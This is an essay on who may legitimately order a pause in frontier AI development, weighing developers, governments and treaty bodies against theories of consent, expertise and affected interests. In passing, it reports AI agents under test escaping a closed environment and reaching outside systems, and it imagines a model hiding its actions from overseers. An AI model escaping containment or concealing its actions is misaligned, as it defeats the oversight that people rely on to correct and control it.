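# Who may decide that AI development should pause: the authority of developers, governments and the public

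## What is an AI pause, and what does it mean to have the authority to call one?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to a specified activity in developing or using artificial intelligence. That might be training a new model, using a finished one inside the company that built it, releasing it to the public, or giving particular customers or countries access to it. Most proposals concern the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models of their time. The debate focuses mostly on Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, employees and, more recently, the heads of these companies have asked for a pause or something short of one. People who agree that a pause would be wise may still disagree about who has the right to order one, for themselves and for everybody else.

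The case for slowing down now rests largely on AI's role in building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and that the length of task models could reliably finish alone was doubling roughly every four months. If that trend continues far enough, a system could design and train its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but thought it could do so before most institutions are ready. Supporters of a slowdown want time to learn how to oversee such systems before anyone builds them. Delay can also do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to go slower, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years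 later.

### What a pause stops

A pause can apply to any stage of a frontier model's development or use. The first stage is training, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers. They do this first so that the model predicts text (pre-training), and then so that it does well at set tasks, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. The developer's own staff then use the model, sometimes long before outsiders hear of it. Release makes it available to customers, though someone may later cut off access for some of them.

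In 2026, Anthropic held back the pre-training of its next model for six weeks and also delayed its release schedule, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *AI leaders beg* (2026). They also describe a proposal by Amodei to restrict internal use by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The White House restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by temporarily banning their export over security concerns, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

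The effect of a pause order depends on which activity it names. A company that stops releasing models but still uses them to write code and run experiments gives up revenue, yet may barely delay its next model. A halt to training leaves existing models on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry's frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that match safeguards to model capabilities, had dealt mainly with the use of finished models and much less with what happens during development, as reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Employees also differ over which activity should stop. VandeHei and Allen write that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, while some want to stop training new ones entirely.

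Pacing is a weaker measure than a pause because it limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping the work. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman that it does not mean "stopping". A prohibition is stronger than a pause because it stays in force unless somebody lifts it. In practice these measures overlap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the 60-to-90-day wait he proposes in the same essay is itself a pause on a single use of a new model.

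### Who does the stopping

In a unilateral pause, one developer halts its own work. In a coordinated pause, several developers agree to halt theirs. In a mandated pause, a public authority orders developers to halt, and they must obey.

Anthropic argued in its June post that a single laboratory could stop immediately but would accomplish much less than a group, since the main effect would be to change who was in front. The company thought a meaningful coordinated pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check that the others had stopped. Checking is the hard part because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and data it needs have many ordinary uses, and a laboratory that carried on in secret could take the lead. Readers may want to discount a company's account of why it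 should not stop alone, but detection would be difficult no matter who pointed it out.

A mandate deals with part of the problem because it also binds developers who don't want to pause. But it applies only within the government's reach, so a national mandate leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these types. On 29 September 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The government hosted the agreement but didn't require anyone to sign it.

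### Capacity, legal authority, legitimacy and standing

People who argue about who may call a pause often use the word "authority" for several different things, including the mere capacity to stop the work. On a building site, a crane driver can stop work by taking her hand off the lever, and a vandal can stop it by cutting the power cable. Both have the capacity to stop it, but having that capacity doesn't give anyone the right to use it.

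The city's building inspector has legal authority over a building site even if he never operates its machinery. When he issues a stop-work order, the firm must send its workers home, and a court will penalise it if it refuses.

Suppose the inspector issued the order because his brother is building a rival tower across the road. The order binds the firm until a court strikes it down, so he still has legal authority. But he lacks normative legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. Theories differ over whether that right comes from consent, fair procedure or good results. Legitimacy also has a sociological sense, which is whether people accept that someone has the right to decide. The neighbours know nothing about the brother and accept the order without complaint, so the inspector has legitimacy in this sense, even though he lacks normative legitimacy by most accounts of what he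 owes them.

Standing entitles a person to make a decision or to demand one. A neighbour whose cellar wall has cracked has a legal claim against the building firm. A father whose children walk to school under the crane has a moral claim, even if no statute mentions him. A surveyor who has measured the lean of the crane's base has standing because of what she knows. None of them can issue a stop-work order, but each has a stronger claim to a hearing than a passer-by who dislikes tall buildings.

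In AI, the capacity to halt development, the legal authority to order a halt and the standing to call for one often belong to different parties. A frontier developer can halt its own training run today but cannot halt a competitor's. A government may have legal authority over a run that it cannot detect. The engineers who build the models have standing because of their expertise, and the people who will have to live with the results have standing because they are affected, but neither group can give an order that binds a company.

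Legitimacy is the most disputed of the four. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be free to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is close to the worry about the inspector's brother, and it would have some force even if Amodei were entirely sincere, because it concerns the position he decides from as well as his motives.

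### The calls since 2023

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not pause quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed, but the laboratories did not stop. Amodei now says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

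In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It wants the prohibition to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It is not addressed to anyone in particular. In its press release, the institute complained that technology companies were going ahead without broad public consent.

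In a June 2026 post, the AI developer Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It did not ask anyone to stop immediately, but expected to use the option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Quartz interpreted the post as a call for a mechanism through which developers and governments could act together.

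On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and reached outside companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week later, signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They also wrote that industry, government and society at large "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). Like Anthropic in June, they were asking for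 the means to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown. OpenAI, responding as a company, said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Amodei's September essay went further. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote, and he addressed both his competitors and the governments of democratic countries. He set out three steps:

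- Each frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

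Altman agreed within hours, and said soon afterwards that companies need not wait for legislation before they began.

Then, on 30 November, three laboratories made statements. Amodei outlined legislation for the US Congress that VandeHei and Allen say would let the government block the training or release of a model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people; VandeHei and Allen add that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Burnham hopes to secure the pact through the G20 group of large economies, whose summit he hosts in 2027, according to The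 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Amodei's November proposal is the clearest of these about who would give the order, which is a government acting under a law passed by a legislature. Most of the others name an action but leave open who may order it. The 2023 signatories wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but they addressed their request to the companies those leaders run, with unspecified governments as a fallback. The 2025 signatories set conditions for ending a prohibition, but did not say who would impose it or who would certify that the scientists agree and the public has been persuaded. The employees asked Washington to help build the tools for pacing, which does not settle who would get to use them. Anthropic listed this gap among the problems to solve. It wrote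 in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it "and who adjudicates", but it did not propose an adjudicator.

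## What would make a decision to pause legitimate?

Whoever took the adjudicator's role that Anthropic left open would need a right to tell other people to stop work. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, divides this right into authority and legitimacy. A body has authority if its command puts others under a moral duty to obey. It has legitimacy if the process behind the command makes it permissible to issue and enforce it. Suppose an agency orders a six-month halt and a laboratory keeps training. The agency's authority would make the laboratory's refusal wrong, while its legitimacy would permit it to fine the laboratory. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, include both in legitimacy.

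On either usage, a rightful order gives people a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds whether or not they think the order is a good one. If a laboratory stops because the evidence persuaded it to, it isn't obeying anyone, so legitimacy matters when the laboratory has read the evidence and still disagrees.

A developer that pauses its own training gives orders only to its staff, who agreed to take direction when they took the job. Most theories of authority therefore give no grounds for objecting to a unilateral pause. Legitimacy is harder to establish when someone wants to require other developers to pause.

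### Consent and democratic authorisation

The simplest source of a right to decide for people is their agreement. Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and that expertise alone isn't enough. If three laboratories sign a contract to stop together, none can complain when the others hold it to the contract. But the contract doesn't bind a fourth laboratory that refused to sign, and a signature obtained by threats has no moral force. If a government told companies to join a nominally voluntary accord or lose their public contracts, their agreement would carry little moral weight.

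Most people have never agreed to their government. John Locke argued that they consent by enjoying the benefits of the state. Estlund objects that nobody can consent without realising it, since the point of asking for consent is to let the person decide. The same objection applies to the idea that people who use chatbots have accepted the risks of building more powerful ones. Estlund also finds it odd that consent theory has conditions that invalidate consent, such as coercion, but none that invalidate a refusal. If some refusals were invalid, they would have the same effect as consent. One example might be a laboratory that believed the danger was real but refused to pause only because it wanted to beat its rivals. The case would be much harder if the laboratory sincerely thought the pause was a mistake.

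Democratic authorisation gives each person an equal say instead of requiring everyone to agree. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature passes a statute, and the statute empowers an agency to order a halt. Buchanan and Keohane warn that popular control can become nominal as the chain of delegation lengthens. When a legislature lets an official stop any training run she considers "unsafe", it decides who can order a halt but leaves almost everything else to her.

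### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

The philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which he revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority*, does not rely on consent or votes. Its main condition is the normal justification thesis. *The Service Conception*, a later discussion of Raz, restates this as the claim that someone has authority over a person if that person would conform better to the reasons she already has by following the orders than by not following them. Raz adds that the matter must be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a walker in fog follows a mountain guide because she already wants to get down alive, and that matters more than choosing her own path.

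This theory supports a mandated pause better than one might expect. Every developer already has reason not to cause a catastrophe, but it can't see its rivals' test results and, as Anthropic argued in June, it achieves much less by stopping alone. A body that could see every developer's results and stop all developers at once would help each one act on that reason.

On Raz's account, however, a body has authority over people only on subjects where it does better than they would. Much of the expertise on frontier models is currently inside the companies, so a laboratory that understood its model better than the agency did might have no duty to obey the agency. Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they can. This doubt is serious for AI, because judging whether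 an agency is good at spotting dangerous training runs takes much of the knowledge needed to spot them. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's account also fails to capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. If a panel of engineers would choose slightly better than an elected legislature, the panel has the stronger claim to authority under Raz's test, whatever the voters think of it.

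Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that they may therefore rule. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that if knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone who mistakenly doubts it. To prevent this, he requires that a justification for power be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude crazy and vicious views but include many mistaken ones.

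Informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Others think that figure is absurd. On Estlund's account, Hubinger would not be entitled to stop a rival even if he were right. Nor would a company settle who gets to decide whether to go ahead by being right that its model is safe.

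In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that "because I know best" is a better claim to rule than "because there are more of us". Jason Brennan's reply, which Caplan relays in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, is more careful. Brennan holds that incompetence can disqualify people from having power over others, but not that expertise is enough to entitle them to it. On this view, one can object to a legislature that halts AI training without understanding it, and still not claim that engineers should rule instead.

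Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to get things right more often than chance, in a way that all qualified points of view can accept. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it gives everybody the same chance. He compares democratic authority to that of a jury. A jailer may not free a convict because he privately thinks the verdict is wrong. The verdict binds him because a trial is a reasonably good way of finding out who committed the crime. By the same reasoning, a halt that followed open hearings, in which the laboratories raised objections and got answers, could bind them even if the danger later turned out to be small. A halt that ministers decided on overnight might not bind them, even if the ministers happened to be right. The weak point is that Estlund doesn't give a complete list of what disqualifies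 a point of view, so in a bitter argument about AI each side will be tempted to call the other's view disqualified.

### Bodies that no electorate controls

Many proposals for a pause need an international body, but there is no world electorate to authorise one. Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies in this position, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They first reject the usual test, whether states consented to the body. Dictatorships have no legitimacy to pass on, weak democracies may have no real choice about joining, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a test, because the institutions and shared public it would need don't exist.

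They ask instead for the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, as a strong presumption, and for three further things:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and stated goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle.

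The more of these criteria a body meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though in desperate circumstances it might be legitimate even if it fails one. A pause authority that stopped some laboratories but quietly spared those of a powerful member would fail the integrity criterion, even if the pause did some good.

Comparative benefit is a difficult test to apply to a pause, because if no disaster happens, supporters will credit the pause and critics will say there was never any danger. When outsiders can't judge an institution's results, Buchanan and Keohane look at whether it gives out the information critics would need, justifies its decisions in public, and lets outsiders challenge even the terms on which it is held to account. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the engine. Keohane later adapted these standards to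 territories without strong government or real democratic publics, so they can apply to some extent beyond treaty bodies.

Political scientists who study the European Union describe the same disputes with just three terms. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision serves them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision-making process, including its openness and accountability. She argued that good results can sometimes make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. A good process can't make up for the lack of either, in her view, but a corrupt or incompetent one damages both. Because it is so hard to show how well a pause serves people, whoever orders one will have to rely heavily on participation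 and process. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose concrete requirements for the process, including a record of who made the decision and who challenged it beforehand.

### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The idea, also called the affected-interests principle, goes back at least to the Roman law of Justinian. Fung and Gray (2024) introduce it in *The All-Affected Principle* with an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, improving the weather in some countries and worsening storms in others. The principle is appealing in AI because a few companies in one or two countries make decisions with consequences for people who cannot vote there.

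Robert Dahl, the political scientist who gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern wording, was also uneasy about it. He recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. Robert Goodin accepted the implication. In 2007, as Fung and Gray report, he concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He included "possibly" because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and what is decided depends on who gets to vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's wide reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of determining who should take part in which decision. For frontier AI, all eight billion of us would get a vote, whether the decision concerned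 a six-month halt or permission to carry on.

Weighting people's votes would make the all-affected principle more discriminating. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's say should rise in proportion to her stake. They imagine three people and three decisions, each of which matters immensely to one person and hardly at all to the other two. With equal votes, each person loses the decision that matters most to her by two to one, whereas with weighted votes she wins it. A patient whose cure a pause might delay would get a heavy vote, but so would anyone whom an uncontrolled system might kill. If the chance of a catastrophe is ten per cent, that second group includes everybody and outweighs the patients, but if there is no chance of one, the patients' votes dominate. So the weights can't be worked out until somebody has settled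 the size of the risk, which is what the two sides disagree about.

People not yet born may have the most to gain or lose from the decision, but they can't vote on it. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that distant future people aren't "affected" in the relevant sense, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. This view has some support, because large decisions change who is born, and someone who would never have existed without the pause can hardly complain that it made her worse off. Many people will still feel that a decision that prevents any future people from existing has left somebody's interests out.

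A narrower principle would give a say only to those whom a decision binds, but that group is growing too. In Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin observes that states increasingly apply their criminal law to foreigners abroad. *Defining the demos* puts less weight on who votes and more on what any group may do to outsiders. On that view, a national legislature doesn't have to give a vote to the Kenyans and Peruvians whom its AI policy affects, but it may not inflict certain harms on them. Fung and Gray also mention weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision makers to consider people's interests. These seem more workable for a pause that has to begin within weeks.

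### Does going ahead need permission too?

Critics of a pause often ask who gave anyone the right to delay medicines and economic growth for everybody else. Supporters can reply that nobody elected the companies building these systems either, and that if a pause needs authorisation because it harms others, continuing development should need it too because it puts them at risk. The affected-interests principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, applies equally to both choices.

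The liberal reply is that freedom to act is the default. In the tradition of John Stuart Mill, people may do as they like unless they harm others, and anyone who wants to restrain them has to justify it. On this view, a laboratory needs no permission to train a model. It needs none to stop either, because a patient has no claim on a product that the laboratory hasn't made. An official who forbids the work does need authorisation. The reply therefore protects a unilateral pause as much as a decision to go ahead, and puts the burden of justification on whoever mandates a pause.

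But the same tradition has never included a freedom to endanger the neighbours. A man may get drunk at home, but he may not then fly a light aircraft over the town, even if he lands safely. The people below didn't agree to the risk, and most of the world hasn't agreed to the risks of frontier AI. However, almost everything imposes some risk on somebody, and a rule against all such risks would forbid driving to work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick suggested that a community may forbid some risky activities if it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. This might justify paying a small developer that is forced to halt. Compensating victims afterwards would not work for extinction, because no one would survive to receive the money.

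So the argument depends on how large the risk is, whether those exposed to it share the benefits, and whether the harm could be undone. The default of letting development continue would be hard for a liberal to defend if they thought the chance of catastrophe was one in ten, and hard for a campaigner to attack if they came to think it was one in a billion. Delay also does irreversible harm to people who die waiting for a treatment.

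Governments already prohibit some activities until a regulator approves them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments need advance approval, and suggests that frontier training runs might one day need it too. Under such a rule, a company would have to make its case before starting a run, and couldn't proceed if the regulator didn't respond. The symmetry argument gives a reason to consider this rule, but it doesn't establish who the regulator should be, because a laboratory can have no right to impose a risk without its competitor, or the nearest government, having the right to stop it.

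### One halt, ordered three ways

Imagine that tests show a half-trained model hiding its actions from its overseers. The proposed response is a six-month halt to training any larger model, while existing models stay on sale. In the first version, the chief executive of the company halts the company's own training and publishes nothing. In the second, a national agency acts under a statute, holds two weeks of hearings and stops every developer in the country. In the third, a treaty body of sixty states, some of them dictatorships, publishes its evidence and orders a halt in all of them, but one country with a frontier developer has not joined the treaty.

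| Account | The company | The agency | The treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Passes, since it binds only itself | Fails for developers that never agreed | Binds the states that joined |
| Democratic authorisation | Has none, but commands no outsiders | Passes | Partial, through its democratic members |
| Raz | Has no authority over rivals to justify | Passes where it judges better than the developer | Passes if the outsider doesn't defeat the purpose |
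| Estlund | Needs no authority over itself | Passes if the hearings were a sound and acceptable procedure | Doubtful without a procedure that qualified views accept |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Weak if judged by their tests, because of its secrecy | Open to challenge at home, less so from abroad | Passes if democracies keep consenting and it acts as it promised |
| Scharpf and Schmidt | Little input or throughput | Strong on both at home | Weaker input, good throughput |
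| Affected interests | Fails | Leaves out foreigners | Comes closest, but omits non-members and the unborn |

The theories differ most over a company's decision to halt its own development. Under the consent theory, the halt is blameless. Under the affected-interests theory, it is illegitimate, because it affects a patient waiting for a drug who had no say in it. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the halt illegitimate has a reason to think that being affected by a decision isn't enough to earn a vote on it. But that person then can't object to the company going ahead just because doing so affects people who weren't asked. They have to argue instead that going ahead imposes a risk on those people.

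A developer might understand the model better than the agency does and be confident that the tests gave the wrong result. Raz's theory may then release the developer from any duty to obey, but Estlund's does not, just as a jury's mistake does not entitle a jailer to free the prisoner. The agency's lawyers would prefer Estlund's theory, but they would have to show that the two weeks of hearings were not just for show.

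The treaty body seems to have the strongest formal claim to legitimacy, but that claim depends heavily on how it got its members. Belfield's proposal would let only states with certified regulation import advanced AI chips. This would give states a strong reason to join, and it might well make a halt work. But a small democracy could sign because its economy can't run without the chips, which is close to the predicament Buchanan and Keohane describe for weak states facing the World Trade Organization.

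## Who are the right hands for powerful AI, and who gets to say so?

A developer can accept that it has no right to decide for everybody else and still refuse to pause, because it expects someone worse to take its place. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We are more careful, or more democratic, than whoever would otherwise get there first.
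4. So we should not stop.

### One argument, used by companies and countries

In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed a third, Elon Musk. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Brockman and Sutskever shared his fear, and told him it was therefore a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure under which Musk could become a dictator himself. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes the email.

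Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they weren't confident that it would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, calls building such a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

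In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* applied the argument to countries. He wrote that the idea of stopping was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democratic world stopped. He wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In May, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reported that the company thought closing loopholes in chip exports and cloud access could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

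President Trump's version of the argument omits the need for care. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump said that he worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Eight days later he posted, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*. Trump seems to treat the lead as the aim, whereas Amodei would use a lead to slow down, and by September he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

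Beijing rejected both versions. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chinese experts went further, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik recounts a Chinese state newspaper's story. They said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the goal of containing China. State media have reasons to say this, but it fairly describes part of Amodei's plan, which openly depends on keeping chips from China.

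### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Amodei thinks powerful AI is close to inevitable because it takes little more than data and computing power. But the computing power comes from chips that very few firms can make. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. If democracies can hold China back for years by withholding chips, then China would not carry on at full speed whatever they did. The same governments could also withhold chips from their own companies.

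UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the commercial race as an external force, when leaders like him chose to take part in it. This objection is stronger against the companies as a group than against any one of them, since a single company can leave the race without ending it.

A pause only delays powerful AI. Even if somebody is certain to build it eventually, that is a reason against a six-month pause only if a rival could take the lead in that time. A country 12 to 24 months ahead could pause for six and still be in front. But the United States may not have such a lead yet, because Anthropic says Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence.

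Chinese developers may be close behind American ones partly because they copy them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A scholar of international relations claims in Homeland Security Newswire that slowing AI in the United States would slow it in China too. Copying may help explain why, since a developer that learns from the leader's models has less to learn when the leader stops releasing better ones.

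### Does it matter who gets there first?

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that whoever leads may pull further ahead, since each generation of AI can help to build the next. Besides conquest, he worries that autocrats, who currently need people to carry out their orders, could use AI instead, which might not refuse as people sometimes do.

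*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that foreigners should ask whether the government is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from their government's AI. Outsiders may reasonably care about that suffering, but it isn't the same as a threat to the United States and doesn't justify a race in the name of self-defence.

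The answer also depends on which disaster one fears. It matters enormously who has powerful AI if the danger is that they will use it to seize power, but their nationality hardly matters if the danger is that nobody can control the system. Experts told Chen (2026) roughly this in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, saying that no winner can escape the risks. Someone who fears loss of control should want the most careful developer to lead, and should be ready for everyone to slow down if no developer is careful enough.

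### Judging one's own case

The third step is the weakest because the people who say "we are more careful" are judging themselves. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all say it, at most one of them can be the most careful, and an outsider learns very little about which one it is.

There are also reasons to expect a careful company to become less careful. Matuschak, in the note *Anthropic*, complains that the company's 2023 essay never discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. Free Systems adds the problem of succession. Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance and abolished torture, but his values did not bind the kings who came after him. In January, Free Systems asked what would happen to Anthropic's values if its leadership changed or it sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone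 public, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

Acting on this argument can also speed up the race that its proponents fear. Suppose a careful laboratory thinks that a rival working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its own chance would be 10 per cent. Joining the race looks sensible. But competition makes both of them hurry, which raises the risk to 15 per cent for the careful laboratory and 30 per cent for the rival. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner can cause the catastrophe, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful laboratory had stayed out. If hurrying raised each risk by only a tenth, the overall risk would be 16.5 per cent, and joining would have been right. The case for joining therefore depends heavily on how much one more competitor speeds up the others, a subject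 that Matuschak could not find in Anthropic's essay either.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that staying out has consequences too. If the two most careful of five laboratories leave, the other three still build the models, and legislators have nobody at the frontier to tell them that precautions are practical. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures. Bias also doesn't make a claim false. Some laboratory is the most careful, and outside evaluators with enough access might be able to find out which.

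Even so, the reply supports only the conclusion that a developer should not stop alone, and a developer who believes that should welcome a pause that its rivals join. Free Systems suggests that a company could make this position explicit by promising to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work once its main rivals do the same. Even the safest developer would still have to answer Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", and justify its authority to decide.

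### Comparing the possible holders

Belfield compares three kinds of project that could build advanced AI: a private one, a national one, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The partnership would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, whose costs allied countries shared. He ranks the projects on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Criterion | What it asks | Private | National | Allied |
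|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do people accept the process as fair, and does it share the benefits widely? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Can it keep the system from thieves and spies? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Does it wait for rigorous tests before using the system? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Does it avoid a race that leads to shortcuts? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Does it avoid provoking instability or war? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
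| Not prone to misuse | Is the holder unlikely to use AI to control or harm people? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | Could it actually happen? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield thinks a company faces commercial pressure to hurry and has weaker security than a state. A national project could guard its models best, but it might frighten other countries into racing or threatening it, and might tempt its own government to undermine democracy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its funding from Congress and even the vice president. It would be harder to hide such things from allies and investors.

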